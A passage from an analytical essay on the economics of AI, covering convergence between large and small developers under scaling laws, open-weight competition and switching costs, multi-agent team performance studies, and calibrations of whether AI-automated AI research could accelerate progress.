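The gap is widest after 3.3 years. From then on, shared progress reduces the small developer's loss faster than the large developer's, because the small developer has more reducible loss left.

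After 20 years, the large developer would be spending the equivalent of the world's current yearly output, so its budget must stop growing before then. If the budget levels off, the large developer keeps a fixed multiple of the small one's computing power, but the gap between their models still closes as both approach the floor of 1.7.

The timing is sensitive to the exponent. With an older estimate of 0.057 instead of 0.155, the gap would peak after nine or ten years. The assumption that everyone shares better training methods may matter even more. If small developers got the better hardware but none of the better methods, the gap would peak at 0.55 after almost six years, and then take about 16 years to halve instead of about six. Korinek and Vipra note that most laboratories published their model designs quite freely before ChatGPT's release but have since become more secretive. Companies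 don't have to share their methods, but leaks, staff moves and the companies that still publish all spread them, so the truth is probably somewhere between full sharing and none.

The formula also describes models that learn to predict a fixed body of text. Gundlach and colleagues say they are uncertain about models that learn from their own generated data or from reinforcement learning, which has since become much more important. The MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy's *AI* (2026), a summary of their research, adds that rivals in a contest may keep diverging, because a small difference in skill can decide who wins. A slightly better model for trading shares or breaking into computers might therefore be worth much more than one would expect from its loss.

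Their own check against real models gave mixed results, and they call the data inconclusive. On MMLU-Pro, a test of knowledge and reasoning, the gap between the best models costing $0.50 to $1 per million tokens (pieces of text) and the best at any price had narrowed sharply. But low prices may reflect cheaper ways of running a model rather than a small training budget. When they used model size as a rough guide to training budget, the gap seemed to be constant or growing.

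### When a small difference matters

In the last two columns of the table, the gap in loss shrinks towards zero while the ratio keeps growing, so the companies converge by one measure and diverge by the other. *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown et al., 2026), a follow-up by a team that includes all three of the original researchers, shows that convergence depends on the measure used.

If a measure has an upper limit, such as 100 per cent on a test, developers whose computing power grows at different exponential rates always converge, because the leader gets close to the limit first and then has little room to improve. If the measure has no limit, they converge only if it grows more slowly than log(log C), where C is computing power, subject to a mild condition on the measure's shape. Log C grows in proportion to time for both developers, so the ratio between their values stays at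 about 1.9. Taking a second logarithm turns that ratio into a constant difference of 0.66. On any measure that grows faster than log(log C), including log C, the developer with the larger budget also keeps its advantage indefinitely.

The distinction matters because the same ability can often be measured either way. Fogelson and colleagues imagine two software engineers. One checks an AI system's code every few hours and cares how often the code is right, which can't exceed 100 per cent. The other wants to let the system work unattended for as long as possible, and that time has no obvious limit.

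Suppose one model makes a mistake in 1 step out of 1,000 and another makes 7.2 times fewer mistakes, which is the ratio after ten years in the table. The first gets a single step right 99.9 per cent of the time and the second 99.99 per cent, a difference few people would notice. On a job of 1,000 steps that must all be right, the first succeeds 37 per cent of the time and the second 87 per cent. Customers with short questions could then use almost any model, while those with long projects would have good reason to pay for the best.

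### Cheap followers

OpenAI spent over $100 million training GPT-4, the best model of 2023. In late 2024 the Chinese company DeepSeek reported training a much better model, V3, for just over $5 million. Goldstein and Salib think followers will keep offering nearly the best performance at a small fraction of the cost, so a company can charge monopoly prices for a new ability only briefly.

The $5 million figure leaves out the research that made the cheap training run possible, though Goldstein and Salib reply that others can now repeat the run without redoing the research. A bigger problem is their claim that matching the best model becomes cheap after six months. They cite an estimate that training costs halve every eight months. At that rate, a model that cost $1 billion would still cost about $600 million to match six months later. DeepSeek took longer than six months, and its costs fell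 faster than the general trend. A follower can save more by accepting slightly lower quality, but the argument then depends on customers not minding the difference.

Much of this competition comes from open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Goldstein and Salib estimate that these models trail the best models by about six months, and Fogelson and colleagues say the lag is often less than a year. In September 2026, Xiaomi said its MiMo-V2.6-Pro had scored 46.3 on the Artificial Analysis index, the highest score of any open-weight model in the comparison it cited (SiliconANGLE, *Xiaomi introduces Mimo-V2.6 series open-source AI model family*, 2026). The leading closed models had scored 53 earlier that month.

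Although open-weight models lag only a short time behind closed ones, they account for a small share of spending, at least on OpenRouter, a marketplace where customers can send requests to many models. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026) cites a study of OpenRouter data from May to September 2025. Open models reached about 90 per cent of the performance of closed ones and cost an average of $0.23 per million tokens, compared with $1.86 for closed models. Yet closed models processed about 80 per cent of the tokens. If those average prices apply to all the traffic, closed models accounted for about 97 per cent of spending.

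The paper attributes this to switching costs. A business may have built its software around one company's model, collected prompts that suit it and designed tests for it. These costs are real, but they are an odd explanation for how customers behave on OpenRouter, which exists to make switching easy. Those customers may simply have found the last 10 per cent of performance worth paying for, as the example of the 1,000-step job suggests. A large enough saving can still persuade customers to switch. The start-up Lindy reportedly moved all of its traffic from Anthropic's Claude to DeepSeek.

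### How easily customers switch

People who use chatbots often use more than one. *Beyond Benchmarks*, a survey from March 2026, found that 82 per cent of 170 active users used at least two and 53 per cent used at least three. Most people started with ChatGPT. Of the 21 people who had switched to Google's Gemini as their main assistant, 18 came from ChatGPT. About 31 per cent of Claude's users had switched to it from another assistant, compared with 9 per cent of ChatGPT's.

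In a market with a strong network effect, people would be moving towards the most popular service rather than away from it. However, *Beyond Benchmarks* (2026) has a small sample, and people who use several assistants may not be happy to keep doing so. Among the 45 Claude users, those who used more assistants tended to be less satisfied with Claude, so some may have been looking for a replacement.

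Businesses also spread their work across models. *Demand for LLMs* (Fradkin, 2025) found in OpenRouter's data that applications commonly used several models at once. When a new model appeared, its use rose quickly and then levelled off within weeks. Use would probably have kept rising for longer if each new customer had made the model more attractive to the next. Fradkin also found that some new models mainly took customers from rivals while others brought in new demand, which suggests that customers see the models as different products. However, OpenRouter attracts people who want a choice of models, so its customers probably switch more readily than most.

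*Neural Network Effects*, an Institute for New Economic Thinking summary of Korinek and Vipra's research, warns that the cost and effort of learning a new system could lock people in. Switching may also become harder as assistants learn more about their users, for example by remembering their projects. If people could take that memory to a rival as a text file, much of this added difficulty would disappear.

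Shared protocols could do the same for tools. When every model can use the same connection to a calendar or database, developers write it only once, and a small AI company's customers get as many tools as a large company's. The network effect then belongs to the protocol, as it belonged to the stereo record rather than to any brand of phonograph. Korinek and Vipra recommend common standards for the interfaces that businesses use. They also suggest services that offer several companies' models for one flat fee, because separate subscriptions discourage people from using more than one.

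### A changing lead among the same few companies

Suppose four companies take turns releasing a model, one every three months, and the newest model is always the best. The lead changes four times a year but always passes between the same four companies. Such frequent changes are good evidence against the lock-in in Arthur's model, where an early lead keeps widening, but they don't show that a new company could compete with the four.

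Goldstein and Salib count only about four companies at the frontier: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and perhaps xAI. They think this may be close to ideal. A company that briefly has the best model can earn enough to pay for the next one, and followers soon force its prices down. xAI's quick rise shows that someone with enough money could enter in 2024. But if training budgets keep growing by a factor of 3.09 a year, entering two years later would cost about ten times as much.

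They also describe a future in which four companies each have $10 trillion in annual revenue but only $100 billion in profit, because competition keeps prices close to the cost of running the models. Prices could then be low even with few sellers. But the companies would still have to pay for training. A yearly training budget of $1 billion that grew by a factor of 3.09 a year would pass $100 billion in just over four years. Prices that low could last only if training budgets stopped growing, or if someone other than customers paid for them. Otherwise some of the four would have to leave the market or merge, even if their customers could switch freely.

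Concentration can also differ between parts of the industry. Moggi expects a few companies to control computing and the leading models while many compete to build applications on top of them. An application company can have many competitors and still depend on a supplier that decides what the model costs and when it changes. Being able to switch suppliers limits that power only if more than one supplier has a model that is good enough for the job.

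## Many AI systems working at once

A company that has trained a model can run thousands of copies of it at once. The copies can each work on a separate task, so twice as many copies do twice as much work. They can also cooperate by exchanging messages, dividing up a job or checking one another's answers, and only cooperation could produce something like a network effect among them.

### Train once, run many copies

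The research organisation Epoch AI argues that AI can have increasing returns even if the copies never cooperate. A developer trains a model once and every copy uses the result, much as any number of factories could use the disk-drive design in Romer's example. Extra computing power can therefore run more copies and also train a better model for all of them.

Write K for the computing power that runs the copies (inference compute) and T for the computing power that goes into training. Epoch AI makes two assumptions. With the same model, doubling K doubles output. Developers can also trade one kind of computing for the other, for instance by training a small model for longer so that it costs less to run. If multiplying T by x lets them divide K by x^c without losing output, then output Y is proportional to

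K × T^c

Suppose c is 0.3, so that ten times as much training halves the inference compute needed for the same work. Doubling both K and T then multiplies output by 2 × 2^0.3, or about 2.46. Epoch AI estimates that c is around 1, with substantial uncertainty. At that value, output would quadruple.

This calculation estimates the amount of work done. Epoch AI assumes stable prices but acknowledges that more output could lower them. If a 1 per cent price cut raises sales by 2 per cent, the company that doubled its computing power must cut its price by 36 per cent to sell 2.46 times as much, so its revenue rises by only 57 per cent. Revenue would more than double only if a 1 per cent price cut raised sales by more than about 4.3 per cent.

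The trade between training and inference is also limited, typically to a few orders of magnitude. Beyond that, more of one can't make up for less of the other. Epoch AI shows that increasing returns don't need an unlimited trade, provided that K and T grow roughly together. Even then, the increasing returns must eventually end, because no model can produce a word with less than about one calculation, and for any given task there is probably some amount of training beyond which a better model makes no difference. After that, doubling the computing power only doubles the output.

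Increasing returns matter most when the output adds to K or T, as it would if the copies did AI research or made computer chips. Epoch AI models an economy in which AI systems turn all their output into more chips, and finds that the percentage growth rate keeps rising. Its equations give a long-run feedback strength of 1 + c/(1 + c), which is 1.5 when c is 1 and 1.23 when c is 0.3, so growth accelerates for any c above zero. Epoch AI's informal explanation is that T doubles whenever K does, which would make the feedback strength 1 + c. That is too high because T is the total of all past training and lags behind K when growth accelerates.

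Epoch AI calls many of the model's assumptions unrealistic, including that chips never wear out and that output is proportional to the number of AI workers. The second assumption is reasonable if a million copies serve a million customers, but much less plausible if they all work on one problem.

### How teams compare with a single agent

An agent is a model that works through a task in steps, often using tools such as a web browser. *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six sets of tasks. The study tried four kinds of team. In independent teams, the members worked alone and a final step joined their outputs. Centralised teams had a coordinator, decentralised teams debated, and hybrid teams had both a coordinator and messages between members. To keep the comparison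 fair, Kim and colleagues gave the single agent more steps than each team member.

| Task | Success rate of a single agent | Best kind of team, relative to a single agent | Worst kind of team |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial analysis | 35% | +81% | +57% |
| Web research | 32% | +9% | −35% |
| Office tasks | 63% | +6% | −11% |
| Command-line tasks | 34% | +2% | −19% |
| Fixing software | 52% | −2% | −15% |
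| Planning in Minecraft | 57% | −39% | −70% |

The average change in performance from using a team instead of a single agent was −0.3 per cent across all tasks and teams, so the type of task mattered far more than whether there was a team. In financial analysis, one agent could read the news while another went through company filings and a third looked at operations. In Minecraft, a single agent could make a wall by looking up the recipe, moving the materials and crafting the item. A team assigned one agent to find the recipe and another to check an inventory that every agent could already see, and then used much of its budget on messages.

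The independent teams did badly partly because the final step put the members' outputs together without comparing them or taking a vote. Their results therefore don't show that independent attempts are useless.

The teams and single agents also probably did not use equal computing power. Centralised teams had an overall success rate of 46 per cent and single agents 47 per cent, yet Kim and colleagues report about three times as many successes per token for the single agents. Both results can be right only if the teams used about three times as many tokens, which would bias the comparison in the teams' favour.

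Kim and colleagues conclude that using a team of agents stops helping once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45 per cent of tasks. Some such pattern is unavoidable because success rates can't exceed 100 per cent, so a rate of 35 per cent can almost triple, while one of 63 per cent can rise by at most 59 per cent of its value. The evidence for the threshold is weak. The threshold depends on an estimate that extra agents help less when one agent already does well, and this estimate is no longer statistically significant once the analysis allows for there being only six sets of tasks. The tendency of teams to do better on tasks that single agents also do well remains significant, but it isn't evidence of saturation. The rule did hold in 15 of 16 checks on software and command-line tasks, though each check used only 20 tasks.

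Kim and colleagues varied team size for only two models, both from Google, using up to nine agents. Gemini 2.0 Flash did best with seven. For the stronger Gemini 2.5 Pro, decentralised teams peaked at a smaller size and centralised teams showed diminishing returns beyond five. They also describe a hard limit of three or four agents under a fixed budget, but they infer it from how many turns different kinds of team took, and the peak at seven contradicts it. Their budgets averaged only 4,800 tokens per trial, which would give each member of a team of nine about 530 tokens, or a few paragraphs. Larger teams might do better with more tokens.

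Other studies don't point to a single best size either. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) reports that agents building web applications each used the fewest tokens in teams of about eight, though total token use kept rising with team size. It did not measure the quality of the applications. In *Scaling Teams or Scaling Time?* (2026), larger teams generally did better, but with the model Qwen3-32B a team of three outperformed a team of five.

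### Teamwork or just more attempts?

A team of five agents produces at least five answers, so if it does better than a single answer from one model, researchers can't tell whether the cooperation or the extra attempts helped. A fairer comparison is with a majority vote among independent answers.

Whether debate among AI agents improves accuracy can depend on what it is compared with. In *PACE*, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi (2026) reanalysed a 2025 study by Choi and colleagues that covered 14 combinations of model and test. On average, a single answer was right 67.0 per cent of the time, a debate among five agents 71.5 per cent, and a simple vote among five answers 74.7 per cent. The vote also took less computation, because it used the answers the five agents had given before their debate.

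Sajjadi Mohammadabadi audited nine studies, comparing teams of agents with voting or with single agents on a similar budget. Teams scored 4.2 percentage points lower on average, doing worse in eight of the studies and better in one. This is fairly good evidence that many reported gains came from extra attempts, although the studies matched different resources, with some counting tokens and others counting answers.

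The evidence is mixed. *Multi-Agent Reasoning Improves Compute Efficiency* (2026) argues that teams make better use of computing power, based mainly on experiments with Llama 3.1 70B and 1,000 questions from MMLU-Pro. On the same test, Sajjadi Mohammadabadi found that an open-weight model scored 1.5 points lower with debate than with voting when both used the same number of tokens. Whether teams use computing power better may therefore depend on the model and on how the team works.

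### Why extra agents add less

Voting works best when agents make different mistakes. If five agents are each right 70 per cent of the time and their mistakes are independent, the majority is right 84 per cent of the time. If they all make the same mistakes, the majority is right only 70 per cent of the time.

Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026), in *The Ringelmann Effect in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, use a formula from survey statistics to express this overlap as an effective team size:

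N/(1 + (N − 1)ρ)

N is the number of agents and ρ is the correlation between their answers. However many agents join, the effective size can't exceed 1/ρ.

| Correlation ρ | 3 agents | 10 agents | 30 agents | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2.5 | 5.3 | 7.7 | 10 |
| 0.54 | 1.4 | 1.7 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.85 | 1.1 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 |

The last two rows use correlations that Bertalanič and Fortuna estimated for teams of models debating difficult multiple-choice questions. The correlation was 0.85 for identical copies of Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model, and 0.54 when it was mixed with models from two other companies. The identical copies agreed almost completely before exchanging any messages, so preventing the exchange would not have made their answers much more diverse.

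On maths problems, where the copies disagreed more at first, debate made their answers more alike and raised accuracy by 16 percentage points, from about 10 per cent. But accuracy rose by 18 points when each copy reconsidered its answer alone, so the benefit of debate probably came from the second attempt rather than from the other copies' arguments.

Agents also agree when they are all correct, however, so a low effective team size doesn't mean a team performed badly. A stronger model that was right 87 per cent of the time on its own had an effective team size of only 1.02 in a team of five, which left little for a vote to improve.

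*Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity* (2026) supports the case for mixed teams. With the same total number of calls, teams of 2 to 16 identical agents showed diminishing returns, and more varied teams did better. But a different model doesn't help if it is much worse. When Kim and colleagues tested centralised teams, those that mixed strong and weak models performed 12.6 percentage points worse on average than those with only strong models.

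More varied attempts help only if somebody can identify the best one. If each attempt succeeds 30 per cent of the time and failures are independent, ten attempts include at least one success 97 per cent of the time, but picking one at random still succeeds only 30 per cent of the time. *Evaluating Test-Time Scaling of General LLM Agents* (2026) found that parallel attempts brought no consistent gain for ten leading agents on realistic tasks, because the agents couldn't reliably tell which attempt was right.

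Even if the best attempt is always chosen, returns to repeated attempts diminish. *When Agents Slow Down* (2026) rates solutions on the Elo scale from chess, where a lead of 400 points means odds of 10 to 1. Running ten times as many independent sessions adds 400 points, because when one session is compared with ten others like it, the best solution is ten times as likely to come from the ten. A thousand sessions are therefore only 1,200 points ahead of one. In one long session, the agents tested improved faster than this at first but eventually more slowly, so with a large enough budget it was better to start additional sessions.

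Cooperation also requires agents to read one another's messages. In a debate where everyone reads everyone else's latest answer, the number of messages grows with the square of the team's size. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi derives how many independent answers would use as many tokens as a debate. If an answer is as long as the question, a two-round debate among 5 agents uses as many tokens as 20 independent answers, and a debate among 10 uses as many as 65. A coordinator reduces the number of messages but may become a bottleneck.

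Agents that all have the same information can't give each other any more, though their messages may prompt further thinking. Messages should be more useful when each agent knows something the others don't. Sajjadi Mohammadabadi tested this by dividing the evidence for a puzzle among the agents. When they debated, the agents still did worse than random guessing among the four options, so they weren't combining what they knew.

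Some work also has to happen in order. Suppose a job takes one agent ten hours, and four of those hours are steps that each depend on the one before. Ten agents that divide the other six hours of work perfectly can finish the job in 4.6 hours. Adding more agents can't bring the time below four hours, though a faster or more capable model could.

### Agents in an adoption game

AI agents may also face network effects as customers, for example when they choose a service for the people they represent. Liu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *When Machines Meet Each Other*, tested how they might behave. They gave 50 agents, all running on GPT-5, a choice of whether to join an activity at a given price. The benefit to each agent was

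v + βN − p

where v is the agent's own value for the activity, from 0 to 49, N is the number of participants and p is the price. The strength of the network effect, β, was either 0.25 or 0.75. Each agent predicted how many would join and then decided whether to join itself.

Liu and colleagues compared these predictions with fulfilled expectations, where the number of agents who join equals the number expected to join. At a price of 42.49 and a β of 0.75, that number is 30. If everyone expects 30 participants, the network is worth 22.5 to each agent, so the 30 agents with values of 20 or more join.

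When the agents had no earlier results to look at, they expected too few participants at low prices and too many at high prices. Qwen3-Plus, a model from another company, showed the same pattern. In other trials, the price changed from round to round and the agents could see some of the earlier results. The table shows the typical error in GPT-5's predictions, in number of participants.

| Price path and history | Weak network effect | Strong network effect |
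|---|---|---|
| No history | 6.7 | 14.0 |
| Rising prices, shortest history | 6.2 | 11.1 |
| Rising prices, longest history | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| Falling prices, shortest history | 9.0 | 17.2 |
| Falling prices, longest history | 2.5 | 5.0 |
| Swings that narrow, shortest history | 15.9 | 18.7 |
| Swings that narrow, longest history | 6.5 | 13.9 |
| Swings that widen, shortest history | 17.2 | 18.7 |
| Swings that widen, longest history | 4.3 | 9.1 |

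The prices in the experiment correspond to 0, 10, 20, 30, 40 and 50 participants, so an agent that always predicted 25 would have an error of 17.1. With a strong network effect and no history, GPT-5 did only slightly better than this baseline. With a short history and fluctuating prices, it sometimes did worse, probably because the price in the previous round, and therefore the turnout, had been very different.

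Longer histories helped a lot when prices moved steadily in one direction. Liu and colleagues interpret this as a sign that language models predict from past patterns instead of working out the equilibrium. A simpler explanation may be that GPT-5 lacked the information to calculate the equilibrium. Their list of what each participant knows includes its own value but not the others' values. If GPT-5 didn't have those values either, past turnout was its best evidence.

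The larger errors with a strong network effect don't necessarily mean that GPT-5 reasoned less well, because the same misjudgement has a larger effect in that case. Raising the price by 1 reduces the equilibrium by about 1.3 participants when β is 0.25 and by 4 when β is 0.75.

The experiment also can't show whether AI agents would tip a market or become locked in. When agents expect one more participant, at most about 0.75 more join, so each price in effect has only one equilibrium and no critical mass. Liu and colleagues didn't run the game with people, who might also have missed the equilibrium.

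### An assumed gain from the square of the number of agents

Some forecasts assume that large numbers of AI agents will benefit from a powerful network effect. Qian and Liu (2025), in *Socio-Economic Model of AI Agents*, conclude that interaction among agents makes economic output grow by far more than the sum of their individual contributions. In their model, the network effect multiplies output by

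1 + ηp²

where p is the number of AI agents divided by the number of workers and η is the largest possible gain. Qian and Liu didn't discover the squared relationship by observing agents or simulating their interactions. They introduce it as an assumption, which they justify by Metcalfe's law. The model has no correlated errors, message costs or tasks that must happen in order.

The other inputs have little to do with agents working together. Qian and Liu set η at 0.07 based on a study of LinkedIn, a network of people. Their initial number of agents, about 150 million, is an estimate of how many people in China use generative AI at work.

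Even with these assumptions, the network effect is small. Qian and Liu report that it adds 0.15 per cent to output in the first year and 0.40 per cent by the twentieth, while AI without the network effect adds about 23 per cent. The parameters they list give 0.28 and 0.73 per cent, so there seems to be an error, though the effect is small either way.

If the gain were proportional to p instead of p², the maximum would still be 7 per cent, but the gain in the twentieth year would be 2.3 per cent. Squaring p makes the gain smaller at every level below full adoption and makes it grow faster as agents spread. The simulation can't show which version is right, because the shape of the curve was one of its inputs.

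## AI used to improve AI

AI developers already give much of their work to AI. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems wrote over 80 per cent of the code that Anthropic approved in May 2026, compared with a few per cent in January 2025. If better models speed up AI research and that research leads to better models, each reinforces the other, as technology and population did in Kremer's account. Several economists have tried to work out whether this loop could keep accelerating without more staff or chips.

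### How the loop works

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) starts with algorithmic efficiency, A, which doubles when a new method halves the computing power needed to train an equally capable model. By one measure in the paper, the training needed to match GPT-2, an OpenAI model from 2019, had fallen by a factor of 700 by 2026.

Better algorithms make new models more capable, and more capable models add to the research effort that produces better algorithms. A also affects its own growth directly, because past discoveries can make new ones easier or harder to find (the exponent φ in Jones's equation). The feedback strength is the direct effect plus the product of the elasticities around the loop:

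r = φ + λ × e × c

Here c is the percentage rise in capabilities when algorithmic efficiency rises by 1 per cent, and e is the percentage rise in research effort when capabilities rise by 1 per cent. As in Jones's equation, λ measures how much extra research effort speeds up discovery. If r is above 1, progress accelerates even if staff numbers and computing power stay the same.

It is hard to measure φ and λ separately, but rearranging the condition avoids the problem. As long as φ is below 1, r exceeds 1 exactly when

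λ/(1 − φ) × e × c > 1

The fraction λ/(1 − φ) is the return to research. When growth is steady, it equals the growth rate of A divided by the growth rate of research effort, so past trends are enough to estimate it. We call the whole product the loop ratio. It crosses 1 when r does, but the two are not the same number. For example, if λ and φ are both 0.5, a loop ratio of 0.56 gives an r of 0.78.

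### A rough calibration

Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have each tripled every year, which implies a return to research of 1. They measure capabilities with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many test results into one scale. A tenfold increase in training compute adds about 15 points, so a 1 per cent increase adds about 0.065 points. They assume that better algorithms have the same effect as more compute.

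If each extra point on the index raises research effort by about 15 per cent, a 1 per cent improvement in algorithms, which adds 0.065 points, raises research effort by 1 per cent. That is just enough for the loop ratio to reach 1. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach that ratio if switching to the newer model raised its research output by 15 per cent.

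The actual gain per point seems to have been smaller. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025. At that time, studies hadn't clearly shown that AI made engineers any faster. In 2026, Anthropic's staff said that Claude had made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is about 9 per cent per point, which gives a loop ratio of 0.56. Reaching the threshold would have required a nearly twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

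A loop below the threshold can still make progress much faster. Suppose hiring and other outside inputs raise research effort by 10 per cent a year, and the return to research is 1. Algorithms would improve by 10 per cent a year without help from AI, and eventually by 23 per cent a year with a loop ratio of 0.56. If the outside inputs stopped growing, the percentage growth rate would decline.

### How weak the inputs are

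The result depends heavily on how fast algorithms have been improving. The estimate of threefold a year comes from a 2024 study of pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict text. Cunningham and colleagues also list estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. In the table, only this rate changes. The rest of their calibration stays the same, including research effort that triples every year.

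| Yearly improvement in algorithms | What the estimate covers | Return to research | Loop ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | Pretraining at small scale | 0.37 | 0.21 |
| 2.5 times | Pretraining at frontier scale | 0.83 | 0.47 |
| 3 times | Pretraining | 1.00 | 0.56 |
| 3.5 times | The whole development process | 1.14 | 0.64 |
| 10 times | The whole development process | 2.10 | 1.18 |

At the highest estimate, the loop would already be above the threshold. Research effort may also have grown faster than Cunningham and colleagues assume, which would lower the ratio. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing used to run coding models internally had grown a hundredfold in six months. Cunningham and colleagues leave this growth out because nobody outside the companies knows how large the share was initially.

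The fourfold gain in productivity is even less reliable. It is the staff's own estimate, which Cunningham and colleagues think is very likely too high. It also comes from Anthropic's report on Claude Mythos Preview, a different model from the one the 16 points describe. In METR's survey, technical workers estimated gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply a loop ratio of only 0.14 to 0.28.

Staff are also only one input to research. When a company minimises its costs, the elasticity of research effort with respect to each input equals that input's share of spending. If staff account for a third of spending, as one estimate for model development suggests, making them four times as productive raises research effort by only 59 per cent, and the loop ratio is 0.19.

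In another method, Cunningham and colleagues multiply the share of research spending that goes to running AI models by γ, which measures how much a more capable model is worth compared with running more copies. Two old studies put γ at about 0.15 to 0.3. At 0.3, the loop would reach the threshold only if running models took up just over half of all research spending. At 0.15, it would fall slightly short even if running models took up the entire budget. Cunningham and colleagues found almost no data on the actual share.

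Even if the 9 per cent per point figure is right, it's an average over more than a year. If the first 10 points raised productivity by half and the last 6 raised it from 1.5 times to 4 times, the average would be the same. But each of the last 6 points would have added about 18 per cent, which would put the loop ratio slightly above 1.

Cunningham and colleagues think the feedback loop is getting stronger. Going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers far more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2, since the early models could do almost none of their work. They conclude that progress isn't yet accelerating by itself but could start to soon. Because the inputs are so uncertain, the trend seems more informative than the ratio of 0.56.

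### Measurements from inside AI companies

Most evidence that AI is taking over AI research comes from AI companies themselves. The table shows measures from Anthropic and OpenAI, reported by Cunningham et al. or Chan et al.

| Measure | Change |
|---|---|
| Anthropic: share of approved code that AI wrote | From a few per cent in January 2025 to over 80% in May 2026 |
| Anthropic: share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision | From about 1% to 26% in roughly half a year, up to August 2026 |
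| Anthropic: lines of code merged per engineer per day | About 8 times as many in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024 |
| Anthropic: how often AI made better research decisions than people | From 50% for models released in 2025 to 64% in April 2026 |
| OpenAI: share of research computing that ran coding models internally | 100 times as large after six months, by July 2026 |

All of these numbers are rising fast, but none measures how much faster research has become. If writing code took up 30 per cent of a researcher's time and AI did 80 per cent of that work, the researcher would save 24 per cent of their time and could do about a third more work. Producing more lines of code may not help much if the extra code is less useful or people have to spend longer checking it.

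The 26 per cent figure is probably the most informative, because it covers all kinds of research work. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, says that Anthropic divided the work into 378 categories, weighted each by the staff time it took and rated how far AI had automated it. If AI removed 26 per cent of the staff's work and did nothing for the rest, they could do about 35 per cent more. A fourfold gain would require AI to speed up most of the remaining work as well. Anthropic says in a September 2026 post on measuring the pace of AI development that its own models made the ratings. It hasn't published the list of tasks or the individual ratings, so outsiders can't check them.

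AI does much better at some research tasks than at others. In recent tests by Anthropic and OpenAI, models generally beat people who had 8 to 40 hours to solve an optimisation problem, such as making a program run faster, but the models rarely solved complex debugging problems. OpenAI's GPT-6 still fails some of the company's research debugging tasks that experienced researchers can complete, though it may take them hours or days.

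Chan and colleagues conclude that the productivity gains have not yet reached the level needed for an intelligence explosion, their term for an acceleration that compresses years of AI progress into months or less. They think newer systems are probably approaching that level. The group, which includes employees of OpenAI and Anthropic as well as academic researchers, wants governments to require companies to report standard measures of automation.

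### If AI did all the research

Fully automating AI research is not enough to cause an intelligence explosion if each discovery makes the next one much harder. This qualifies the mathematician I. J. Good's 1965 claim that an explosion would "unquestionably" follow if machines could design better machines.

Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) uses an example to show when automated AI research would slow down or speed up. One AI researcher writes one paper a month. After two papers, AI systems become twice as efficient, so the same chips can run two researchers. If the next doubling takes 6 papers and the one after that takes 18, the three doublings take 2, 3 and 4.5 months, and progress slows. If the second and third doublings take 3 and 4.5 papers instead, the three take 2, 1.5 and 1.1 months, and progress speeds up. If that pattern continues,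 efficiency in the model becomes infinite after 8 months.

Each doubling can therefore take more work than the last without slowing progress, as long as it takes less than twice as much, which means the return to research must be above 1. Forethought cites an estimate of 1.4 for computer vision, with a range from 0.8 to 2.4. The central estimates are 0.8 for computer chess and 1.6 for how efficiently game-playing systems learn from data. Chan and colleagues cite later estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 across three areas of AI research. They calculate that AI progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half if the return stayed at those levels and nothing else held research back.

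These estimates assume full automation, so they are not directly comparable with a loop ratio of 0.56. With full automation, an algorithm that halves the cost of running AI doubles the number of AI researchers, so 1 per cent better algorithms mean 1 per cent more research effort. In the calibration by Cunningham and colleagues, they mean only 0.56 per cent more, because people still do much of the work. Even with Forethought's return of 1.4, the loop ratio today would be 0.79. That return could therefore be too low for acceleration now but high enough after full automation.

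The return of 1.4 may also be too high, because the estimate measures effort by the number of researchers. If researchers also had more computing power for experiments each year, some of the progress came from that computing power, and adding researchers alone would have achieved less. The estimate also concerns the efficiency of training models, whereas the number of AI systems that can work as researchers depends on the computing power needed to run them.

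Tadepalli uses the efficiency of running models instead, and doesn't assume full automation. In his model, progress accelerates by itself only if AI both becomes more efficient at tasks it can already do and learns to do more of the tasks that only people can do. With efficiency gains alone, the tasks left to people eventually hold up research. If AI only learns new tasks, a fixed number of chips has to cover more and more work.

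Tadepalli estimates one return for efficiency and another for new tasks, and both must exceed 1 for progress to accelerate by itself. The return for efficiency is its yearly growth rate divided by that of research effort, which is 0.92/0.86, or 1.07. The return for new tasks is 3.45. Both estimates are very uncertain, so he drew 200,000 combinations of plausible values. Progress accelerated by itself in 49 per cent of them. Tadepalli warns that this is not the probability of an intelligence explosion. The percentage depends on the ranges he chose, and the model leaves out the computing power that researchers need for experiments and training.

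In 80 per cent of the draws, efficiency was the weaker of the two. I am less confident of this than that figure suggests, because the method for estimating the automation of new tasks is indirect. It uses METR's measurements of how long a task AI can complete, and assumes that research tasks have a similar spread of lengths. Each time the length of task AI can complete doubles, AI takes over about 60 per cent of the remaining human work. At the rate of doubling since 2023, the share of research that only people can do would shrink by 92 per cent a year.

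Anthropic's measure suggests a much slower rate. The share of work that AI didn't complete mostly on its own fell from 99 to 74 per cent in about half a year, a rate of 44 per cent a year. Putting that rate into Tadepalli's formula gives a return of about 0.8 instead of 3.45. This is only a rough check, since AI may be able to do tasks that Anthropic doesn't yet leave to it, and the pace has been picking up. But it suggests that efficiency may not be the only bottleneck.

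### Research that needs more computing

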